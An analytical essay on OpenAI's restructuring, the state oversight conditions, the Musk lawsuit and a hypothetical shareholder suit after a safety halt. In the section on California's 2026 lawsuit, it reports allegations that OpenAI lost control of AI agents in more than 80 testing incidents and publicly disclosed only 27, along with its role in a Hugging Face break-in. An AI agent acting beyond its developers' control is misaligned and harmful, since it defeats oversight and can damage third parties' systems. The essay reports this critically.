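Suppose a large technology company offered to buy OpenAI Group and the Foundation wanted to accept. The Foundation would have to send Bonta's office all the material facts, and the 21-day period would not start until the notice was complete. The office could hire experts to study the deal and bill the Foundation for reasonable costs. It is less clear what the office could do next, because the memorandum mentions the cost of "making the determination" but never gives the attorney general the power to forbid the sale. If he objected and the Foundation went ahead anyway, he would have to ask a court to stop it. Three weeks is not long to prepare such a case, given that the 2025 review took Delaware more than a year.

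Under this list, the Foundation could sell its ordinary shares, or OpenAI Group could go public or sell a major part of its business, without triggering the 21-day notice requirement, as long as control did not change and Class N kept its rights. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up its Class N stock, which would end the Foundation's sole power of appointment and its approval rights. Transferring Class N to someone else would presumably count as a change of control and so require notice, but the text doesn't say so.

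The other form of supervision is regular contact. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group executives every quarter. OpenAI must help set the agenda and supply "timely information" about its operations and its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain thought in November 2025 that this could produce more oversight than the old structure did, even though the nonprofit now controls less. The states could previously leave their broad power unused for years, but they now have regular meetings scheduled. Nothing about the meetings is public, so it is hard to tell whether oversight has increased.

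OpenAI Group must also publish "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". This is stricter than Delaware's default, under which a PBC reports to its stockholders every two years and need not publish anything. But the memorandum sets no date, standard of measurement or required contents, so a report consisting of anecdotes about doctors using ChatGPT might satisfy the wording. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to cover eight topics, including when the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers, what staff it has, and whether Class N would keep its rights after a listing.

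### What the states could do after a breach

The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI has accepted that court's jurisdiction. Neither side can end the agreement alone, so a future board that disliked the terms could not simply withdraw. But the memorandum lists no penalties or remedies.

For a specific promise, such as publishing a report, the obvious remedy is a court order to keep it. Vaguer promises, such as OpenAI's commitment to have "robust" governance guidelines, would be harder to enforce because a judge would have little to measure the guidelines against. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence.

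The agreement also leaves some doubt about whom the state could sue. Its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, although many of its promises concern what OpenAI Group will do. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's for-profit operating company signed for the nonprofit. If OpenAI Group broke a promise, a court might have to decide whether the agreement binds the company directly. The state could avoid that question by suing the nonprofit, which can replace the company's directors and so has little excuse for tolerating a breach.

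The OpenAI Charter raises a similar problem. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. According to Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in Delaware's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The California memorandum, however, requires OpenAI Group only to publish the Charter, and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would need to be in OpenAI Group's certificate to bind the company, and the certificate does not include it. An attorney general who believed a rival had reached that point would have a hard time getting a judge to order OpenAI to help it.

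Charity law gives the states more power than the agreement does. The Foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and to the public, and if a court finds a breach, it can typically remove directors or make them restore what the charity lost. These powers existed before the memorandum and would remain if it ended.

California could also withdraw its non-objection if the information OpenAI provided was inaccurate or left out material facts, or if OpenAI's business changed in a way that required the information to be updated. The text sets no end point for this last condition. The natural reading is that it ended when the deal closed, because OpenAI's business changes materially every few months and the non-objection would otherwise be worth very little.

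The memorandum does not cover what would happen if OpenAI had misled the state. Before closing, an objection could have stopped the deal. Reversing it now would mean taking shares from investors after more than a year of ownership and trading, and would probably damage the Foundation's own stake. A demand for more shares or tighter conditions seems more realistic, though either would come at the other stockholders' expense.

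### Whether the nonprofit got a fair deal

In the recapitalization, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps and received 26% of OpenAI Group and a warrant. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, object that no independent appraiser confirmed that this was fair value. They argue that a court or another regulator could therefore order OpenAI Group to transfer more equity to the nonprofit.

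The complaint goes a little too far. Moelis was independent of OpenAI, and Delaware News states that Jennings retained it to "fully analyze the proposed transaction". One of her aims was fair financial treatment for the nonprofit. OpenAI had also said in May 2025 that independent financial advisers would support the size of the nonprofit's stake. But neither state's announcement gives any adviser's conclusions, so the public has to take their work on trust. Delaware's list of commitments doesn't mention the stake, and California relied on OpenAI's own assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

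That would matter less if the nonprofit had bargained hard for itself. California's attorney general agreed not to object on the condition that the nonprofit's board gave its approval, but all except one of the board's members would also be directors of the company on the other side of the exchange.

The sum itself is hard to judge because the nonprofit swapped one kind of claim for another. Not For Private Gain cites reporting from 2023 that put the nonprofit's ordinary equity at about 2%, on top of its right to everything above the caps. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that investors would have reached their caps once the company had paid out $1 trillion over its lifetime. Leaving aside the warrant and any new share sales, the two arrangements compare like this:

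| Total the company pays out | Nonprofit under the old terms | Foundation with 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.02 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If the caps take effect after a total payout of *K* and the company eventually pays out *V*, the old terms are worth 0.02*K* + (*V* − *K*) to the nonprofit and the new ones 0.26*V*. These are equal when *V* is about 1.32 times *K*. The nonprofit therefore does better under the new terms even if OpenAI is very successful, but worse if it becomes as dominant as its founders thought possible.

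Whether the exchange was fair depends on how likely the $5 trillion outcome is. With a 5% chance of that outcome and a 95% chance of the $1 trillion one, the new terms are worth $312 billion on average and the old ones $220 billion. If the chance of the larger outcome is 10%, the old terms are worth more, at $420 billion to $364 billion. The warrant would add some value to the new terms in the best cases. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures because OpenAI has disclosed neither the warrant's formula nor the full details of the caps. Not For Private Gain considers it unlikely that the nonprofit received full value, which is a reasonable guess.

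The nonprofit also lost things that a bank cannot easily value, such as day-to-day control of the business and the chance to keep AGI off the market.

### Compliance by December 2026

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments one by one. It is a critic of the restructuring, but it gave OpenAI credit where it could:

| Assessment | Number | Commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
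| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; control through Class N; unchanged mission; publication of the Charter; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets in California; approval rights; the committee's contract with OpenAI Group; its chair's observer role; meetings with the states; 21-day notice; training for directors |
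| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The safety clause; free staff and services for the Foundation; an independent majority on OpenAI Group's board |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance guidelines and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director serving only the Foundation; the first annual report |

"Presumed" is the largest group because much of the evidence is private. For instance, the attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, but the public has not seen it. A breach of one of these commitments could go unnoticed outside OpenAI and the two state offices.

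On 9 September, seven weeks before the 28 October deadline, the founder of the Alignment Research Center became the second director to serve only on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published around the anniversary of the agreement, accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's wording. It would fall short of California's only if "current" director were read literally, and that would defeat the purpose of the rule, because a new director who has never sat on OpenAI Group's board is likely to be more independent than one who has just left it.

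OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report by early December 2026, though Not For Private Gain expected it soon after the anniversary in late October. The memorandum gives no date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year. The delay is still a poor sign, because the report is the one commitment designed to let the public check the others.

The assessments disagree about whether OpenAI has changed its mission. The report card says OpenAI quietly dropped explicit references to safety, while Not For Private Gain found no public change since the restructuring. They may refer to different texts. The memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, while the report card criticizes the wording of OpenAI's mission statement during the restructuring. If so, OpenAI could change how it describes its mission elsewhere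 without breaching the agreement.

The *OpenAI Report Card* discusses the independence of two directors, Adam D'Angelo and the chair, Bret Taylor. D'Angelo held equity in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the agreement. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Neither is an OpenAI employee, and OpenAI Group's board may regard both as independent. An outsider might reasonably disagree, but the memorandum leaves that decision to the board.

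OpenAI had also been slow to add the conditions to the documents its staff work from. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, so it did not mention that the Foundation's committee could stop a release, or even that OpenAI now consists of a foundation and a PBC. An employee following it might not have known about the committee's power. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised an update.

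In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI called on Bonta to reconsider the agreement before any listing and to examine whether the Foundation's governance protects its assets from conflicts of interest. An EyesOnOpenAI member, quoted by the Economic Security Project, warned that the agreement would remain "a potential liability" for OpenAI's investors until Bonta did so.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

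California was investigating OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in became a public issue. Aguilar and Bracy wrote on 22 July 2026 that the attorney general's office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation" in reply to a public records request. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the break-in only the day before, so the investigation probably began for another reason.

In September, Bonta announced a formal inquiry into the attack. The California Department of Justice published *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) at the end of that month. On 16 November, the state sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco.

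The state accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The company also pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack.

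On its first page, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases its claims on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither is a charity statute, and the state could use both against an AI company with no nonprofit parent. The official who signed the memorandum for California is not among the lawyers named on the complaint.

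The state has practical reasons to proceed this way. It can pursue OpenAI Group directly, without first showing that the Foundation's directors neglected their duties or that an undefined phrase like "safety and security issues" covers internal tests. It can also ask for remedies that the memorandum doesn't provide, including an order to end the alleged practices, the surrender of profits from them, restitution, and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

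The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a negligible sum for a company of this size. If it counted one for each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. For investors, an order changing how OpenAI trains and tests its models could matter more than either penalty, since it might delay every later product.

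One allegation in the complaint is relevant to the 2025 conditions, although it does not depend on them. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. The memorandum already provided for regular meetings with the attorney general's office and timely information about OpenAI's operations. If the allegation is true, those arrangements did not give the state the information it needed when a serious incident occurred.

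Suing the Foundation puts Bonta in an odd position, because any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets his office is supposed to protect. Yet leaving it out would have treated the organization that controls OpenAI Group as uninvolved. The complaint's opening paragraphs call both defendants "OpenAI", without separating what the charity did from what the company did. The Foundation may well want to draw that distinction in its defense, but it would then have to explain how much control it exercised during the tests.

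## Musk v. OpenAI

Private parties can also sue over a charity's mission, though their rights are narrower than a state's. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued as a donor. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who heard the case, ruled that a donor could bring such a suit. Musk lost in May 2026 because a jury found that he had sued too late. No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders broke promises to him.

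### The donations and the claims

Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. He left the nonprofit's board in February 2018 and later founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI. According to Wikipedia's *Musk v. Altman*, he first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant that November. He also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant because Bonta had not answered a request to join the case on Musk's side.

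In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers put Musk's donations at about $38 million. They included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. Musk says he donated on the conditions that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that it would make its technology open source, so that anyone could use and modify it. No gift agreement recorded either condition. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation did mention open-sourcing technology, but only "when applicable".

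By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, while the others leaned toward a for-profit affiliate. In September he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Two months later Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they switched to a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie".

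The judge thought a jury could read these notes as evidence of intent to deceive. They could also have been written by someone who was undecided and uncomfortable about misleading Musk. OpenAI pointed out that most of Musk's money had arrived before the reassurances. He paid just under $10 million after leaving the board, about a quarter of the total, so the reassurances can't explain most of his giving.

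Musk and his fellow plaintiffs brought 26 claims. The judge postponed the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, and in January 2026 she allowed a trial on breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, unjust enrichment, and Microsoft's alleged help with a breach. The fraud claims were no longer part of the case by the time the jury received its instructions.

### The 2025 refusal to block the restructuring

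Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case continued. To get one, he had to show that he was likely to win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favored the order.

In March 2025, the judge denied Musk's motion for a preliminary injunction. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), she called his chance of proving a charitable trust a "toss-up". She found his emails "highly suggestive", but there was also evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She thought his bid for OpenAI's assets weakened his claim of irreparable harm.

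She was much more favorable to Musk's position on the other factors. She wrote that if a trust existed, stopping a breach would serve the public interest, and using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause irreparable harm. She offered to hold an expedited trial on the trust claim that fall.

OpenAI (2025) described the decision as the defeat of Musk's latest attempt to slow the company down "for his personal benefit". In *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025), law professor Joseph Grundfest told NBC Bay Area that the judge thought there might well be a charitable trust and a serious flaw in the conversion plan, but needed more evidence. Grundfest's reading is closer to the text, because a judge who considered the claim baseless would not have offered an early trial.

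The plan before her was the one from December 2024, which OpenAI dropped two months after the ruling.

### When a donor can sue

For a long time, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians* (1964), the state's supreme court also allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's own trustees. The court wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public but recognized that an attorney general can't watch every charity. In a 2005 case, a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The donor had paid for the position, and the university had not found a qualified person to fill it.

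Gonzalez Rogers also relied on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that many judges follow. The third edition, unlike the second, includes a charitable trust's "settlor", the person who creates it by giving the money, among those who can enforce it. OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion to end the case before trial that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and that there was no trust. The judge rejected the standing argument. She left the question of whether a trust existed for trial, because the two sides disagreed about whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts.

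OpenAI had a better argument about the route the money took. Musk gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity and through YC.org, a charity that collected money for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. A donor-advised fund owns the money as soon as the donor pays it in. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction and can advise the fund on where to send the money, but the fund doesn't have to follow the advice. OpenAI said Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the donations. The judge answered that Musk had used his right to advise, the funds had followed his advice, and a contrary rule would prevent donors from enforcing a large share of charitable gifts. That is a sensible policy, but it is awkward to treat money as an unconditional gift when it enters a fund and a conditional one when it leaves, and an appeals court might rule differently.

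She also rejected OpenAI's claim that it fell outside the California statute on such suits because it was a Delaware corporation. OpenAI had its charitable assets, main office and primary activities in California. This supports the petitioners who had urged Bonta to act, since OpenAI had raised the same "internal affairs" objection against them.

Musk could sue only over the terms of his own gifts, and the judge dismissed the claims he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf. He also could not sue under California's law against self-dealing by charity directors, which allows suits only by a charity's current members, directors and officers, the attorney general, and people the attorney general authorizes. Musk had asked Attorney General Rob Bonta for that authorization and had received no answer by March 2025.

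Under this ruling, a donor who gave money specifically for open-source AI could sue to enforce that purpose, but not over the directors' general neglect of the mission. The ruling gives no rights to people who buy OpenAI Group stock, because they are investing rather than donating.

### Money for Musk or for the charity

In January 2026 Musk asked for more than $100 billion, which the nonprofit would pay to him personally. His expert multiplied the for-profit company's value by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of that share he attributed to Musk's contributions. For example, if the company were worth $800 billion, the nonprofit owned 25%, and half of that share were due to Musk, the award would be $100 billion. Although the suit was about protecting a charity, the award Musk requested would have taken more than half of what the Foundation held at the end of 2025.

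On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands. He now wanted:

- the defendants' gains, including Microsoft's, returned to the nonprofit;
- Altman removed as a director of the nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman removed as officers;
- the October 2025 recapitalization undone;
- an injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments, with the court keeping power over future product releases and fundraising.

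OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush". It argued that the judge had already said Musk could not bring this kind of claim to recover money for the nonprofit, and that California law lets only directors, a minimum number of members, or the attorney general seek a director's removal. It also noted that Musk had not tried to stop the recapitalization before it closed. His own expert on nonprofits had testified that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings.

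These objections were strong because Musk's standing rested on his own gifts. The claim that best fit his standing would have taken money from the charity, and the claim that best fit the charity's mission seemed to belong to the nonprofit or the state. The judge had reserved remedies for a second phase without the jury, but the dismissal made a ruling on them unnecessary.

### The trial in Oakland

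Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days, including all four founders and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The nine-member jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its verdict, though she had said she would probably accept it.

Much of the evidence on private gain concerned what insiders had received. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, Brockman's stake was worth $30 billion and Sutskever's $7 billion, and OpenAI had made deals with companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested. In 2017 Brockman wrote in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI answered that the Foundation was now worth $200 billion. But a charity's wealth does not show whether its managers took more than they should have or whether it kept its promises to a donor.

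According to the pretrial record, in 2019 the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed into the for-profit company. In early 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". "Private benefit" presumably refers to the tax rule against running a charity for private interests. The document suggests that executives were considering ending the nonprofit's control almost three years before OpenAI publicly proposed it.

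Evidence also suggested that Musk wanted control. Brockman had described the 2017 talks as the only chance "to get out from Elon", and OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk sued out of jealousy and to help xAI. A donor's motives could affect how far a jury believes his account of the gift's conditions, but they do not decide whether the gift created a trust.

The central legal issue was whether Musk's gifts were specific enough to create a trust. The judge told jurors that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, while a gift to the hospital in general does not. Musk said he had given for the safe development of open-source AI for humanity's benefit. OpenAI said he had given to support the organization in general. Because the nonprofit's whole purpose was AI research, the two descriptions overlapped, and without a written gift agreement the jury would have had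 to choose between them based on emails and memories.

### Why the suit came too late

The jury never made that choice. Its verdict form began with the statute of limitations, which sets a deadline for suing. The limitations period starts when a person knows, or should know, that they have a claim. Counting that period back from the day Musk sued each defendant gives a cutoff date, and a claim was too late if he knew or should have known of it before then.

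| Claim | Date of suit | Time allowed | Cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of charitable trust, against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment, against the same defendants | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, against Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

OpenAI and Microsoft could point to several earlier events. Musk testified that in 2017 he began to suspect OpenAI was swindling him. Altman sent him a term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk replied to neither, but after the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially "captured" OpenAI.

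Musk answered that the change had come gradually and that OpenAI had hidden its extent. The draft announcement sent to him stated that investors "should never expect a profit", and nothing in the record suggests that Altman told him about the size of the profit cap or the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets. The Ringer (2026) reports that Musk divided his growing awareness into three phases, the last starting around 2022. His lawyer called Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 a "horse of a different color".

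The investment terms give this argument some support. Microsoft could earn up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, and up to $12 billion on the $2 billion it invested in 2021. The 2023 deal allowed up to $60 billion on $10 billion, the same multiple as in 2021, but the limit would grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. It would therefore restrain profits much less than a fixed cap. Still, Musk had to persuade the jury that the earlier deals had given him no reason to sue, even though he had publicly complained about them for years. The evidence that he cared about the nonprofit structure in 2017 also made it harder to believe that he had missed the change in 2019.

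On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had filed all his claims too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The verdict does not identify which event should have alerted Musk.

### What remains undecided

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He is right that neither the judge nor the jury ruled on the merits, but this also means that theft was not established. The Ringer notes that both sides had agreed to the verdict form, so the order of the questions was no surprise. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came without conditions and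 that the company needed the restructuring to compete, The Decoder reported. OpenAI won without a ruling on either argument.

The judgment ends Musk's three claims unless he wins an appeal. It does not decide whether his gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether the recapitalization was lawful. A victory for Musk might not have settled the lawfulness of the recapitalization either, because his lead trial lawyer had told the judge that the attorneys general's review had "nothing to do with the issues in the case".

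A finding about what Musk knew does not decide when another donor should have known of an alleged breach. If the recapitalization of October 2025 gave a donor a new claim for breach of trust, the three-year period for suing would run until the fall of 2028, well after a possible listing in 2027. OpenAI would probably reply that the real change happened in 2019. A new plaintiff would also need proof that the donation was made for a specific purpose, and few donors are likely to have better evidence than Musk did. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations.

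### The appeal and a possible listing

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, though a ruling that soon would have been unusually fast. His chances look poor, because when he should have known about a claim is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. He would have a better chance if he could show that the judge applied the wrong legal test.

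The verdict removed an immediate obstacle to going public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) described the company, then valued at $852 billion, as still on track to do so, and OpenAI submitted its confidential draft the following month. A reversal would bring back some of the uncertainty but would not make Musk the winner. The case would probably return to Oakland, where the court would decide whether a trust existed and whether OpenAI had breached it before considering remedies.

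Undoing the recapitalization would alarm public investors most, but it is as unlikely here as in a case brought by the states, for the same reasons. If a judge instead ordered a transfer of value to the Foundation, the effect on investors would depend on who provided it. If Microsoft or Brockman handed over existing shares, other stockholders would keep the same percentage of the company. If OpenAI Group had to issue enough new shares to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to 40%, everyone else's combined stake would fall from 74% to 60%, and each holder's stake would shrink by about 19%.

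## A worked example of a shareholder dispute after a safety halt

Musk sued as a donor, so his case shows little about what public investors could do if OpenAI put safety ahead of their returns. No such dispute has reached a court, but much of the law that would govern one already exists. A hypothetical case shows how that law might apply.

Suppose that OpenAI Group has listed its shares and they trade at $83, the price Anthropic set for its own offering. The company is worth $852 billion, its valuation in May 2026. Tests show that a major new model can break into well-defended computer networks. The Safety and Security Committee halts the release, and OpenAI Group's directors comply. The shares fall 30%, to $58.10, which costs stockholders about $256 billion. If the Foundation still owned 26%, it would bear about $66 billion of that loss.

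Stockholders would have trouble suing the committee's members for what they did on the committee, because in that role they act for the Foundation and owe their duties to its mission. The more natural defendants are OpenAI Group's directors, the Foundation as the company's controller, and the company itself if it misled investors about the risk.

### Who owns enough stock to sue

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, on the day they sue. In a listed company worth more than $100 million, shares worth $2 million are enough.

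| Situation | Minimum holding |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI Group unlisted, worth $852 billion | 2%, or about $17 billion of stock |
| Listed, at $83 a share | 24,097 shares |
| Listed, after a fall to $58.10 | 34,424 shares |

While OpenAI Group is private, few investors apart from Microsoft could meet this requirement alone. After a listing, thousands of funds and wealthy individuals probably could. But the fall in the share price would raise the number of shares required. An investor who had paid $2 million for 24,097 shares would hold stock worth $1.4 million after the halt, and would need at least one other shareholder to join the suit.

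Even if the plaintiffs met the minimum, a court would probably treat their claim as a derivative suit, because a halted product hurts the company first and its stockholders only through the value of their shares. Any damages would then go to OpenAI Group. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they owned stock when the directors made the decision, which rules out people who bought after the share price fell. They would then have to ask the board to bring the suit itself, or persuade the judge that the board could not consider such a request impartially.

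### Whether the directors broke the balancing duty

Section 365(b) protects a director's decision if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that Delaware's courts gave no direct guidance on the duties of a PBC's directors until 29 July 2026.

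That case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 it was about to break a loan condition requiring it to hold $17 million in cash. Two of its lenders offered $20 million, on terms that also let them convert nearly $109 million of existing debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's 2021 funding round. Conversion would raise the lenders' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of three directors hired its own advisers, looked for a better offer and approved the deal, although holders of more than half the stock had asked for a vote. Some diluted shareholders sued the three directors for breach of duty and the lenders for helping them.

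In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), the judge dismissed both claims. Under the 1986 Revlon case, the directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available when it sells control. Cook held that this duty does not bind a PBC's directors, because the law requires them to balance price against other interests. He left open whether a court should examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than its other decisions, since section 365(b) protected the committee either way.

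The plaintiffs had conceded that the three directors were disinterested and not grossly negligent. They complained only that the search for a better deal had been poor. Cook answered that a PBC's directors have to inform themselves about three sets of interests, and the complaint covered only the stockholders'. He equated failing the last condition in section 365(b) with "waste", meaning that the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives up, so almost any deal would have met that condition.

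OpenAI Group's directors would have an easier case than MPower's in most respects. A halt does not transfer control of the company, so a court would have less reason to depart from its usual deference to directors. The test results would help show that the directors were informed, and many sensible people would hold back a model that could break into protected networks. If the directors were also disinterested, they would probably win before the plaintiffs could question anyone under oath.

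The directors would have the most trouble showing that they were disinterested. All nine people known to sit on OpenAI Group's board also sit on the Foundation's. Delaware's courts have long held that a person who serves on two boards owes each company full loyalty, and stockholders would argue that these directors had simply done what the Foundation wanted. Stockholders could quote the California Attorney General's memorandum, which bases these directors' annual training on the principle that they owe their duties "to the mission, not to private or other interests". That principle fits their role at the Foundation but not their usual role at OpenAI Group.

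The directors could reply that a conflict usually involves some benefit that other stockholders do not share, whereas the Foundation lost $66 billion when the other stockholders lost money too. Cook also noted that a director is not conflicted merely because one party to a deal chose that director. Sitting on both boards is a closer tie, but the directors would probably still win the argument.

The directors would have an odd problem writing their minutes. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise a PBC's board to record how it considered each of the three interests. But because of the safety clause, a record that the directors had carefully weighed investors' losses would suggest a breach of OpenAI Group's charter. If they left those losses out, they would be depending on the clause being valid.

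Even a director who failed to balance would probably owe no damages. Delaware charters commonly spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. If the director has no conflict of interest, section 365(c) does not treat a failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise. Stockholders could still ask for an order reversing the halt, but few judges would want to force the release of a model that its developer considered dangerous.

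No Delaware court appears to have decided whether a PBC's directors properly balanced the competing interests. MPower's stockholders did not allege in their complaint that the committee had failed to balance these interests, and Cook refused to let them add the point in a later brief. He said they could have asked for the company's records before suing. Not For Private Gain (May 2025) stated that no stockholder had enforced a PBC's public benefit in any reported case. Given the wording of section 365(b) and Cook's ruling, the directors would probably win, but it is uncertain how much evidence of balancing a court would want.

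### Whether the safety clause is valid

If the directors had considered only the mission, the safety clause would give them a second defense, so a stockholder might ask a court to strike the clause down.

The California memorandum calls the clause "consistent with Section 141(a)" of Delaware's corporation law, which puts the board in charge of a corporation unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A charter can use this exception, for example, to give a decision to a particular stockholder instead of the board. The safety clause leaves the decision with the board but changes the goals the board may pursue, so section 141(a) is not an obvious fit. Section 102(b)(1), which lets a charter define and limit directors' powers in any way not contrary to Delaware law, is closer. Not For Private Gain cited it in 2025 when asking for a charter that put the mission first.

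The stockholder would argue that the safety clause violates Delaware law. The state lets members of a limited liability company waive its managers' fiduciary duties almost entirely, so OpenAI could put the mission first in its old operating agreement. Corporations have much less freedom. Their charters can remove a director's liability for careless decisions but generally cannot excuse disloyalty, and a rule against considering stockholders' financial interests looks a little like permission to be disloyal to them.

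The wording of the PBC statute also supports the stockholder's case. Under section 365(a), the board "shall" balance the three interests, with no exception for a charter that provides otherwise. Section 365(c) contains such an exception, which suggests that the legislature left it out of 365(a) on purpose. Under section 361, the PBC rules override the general corporation law where the two differ, which makes it harder to defend the clause under section 141(a) or 102(b)(1).

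OpenAI's best reply is that section 365(a) covers the management of the company as a whole. A company that pursues profit in most of its business but reserves safety decisions for the mission arguably balances profit and the mission. Its charter fixes part of that balance in advance, and every buyer of the stock can read it. Two attorneys general also insisted on the clause, which does not make it lawful but might make a judge slower to strike it down.

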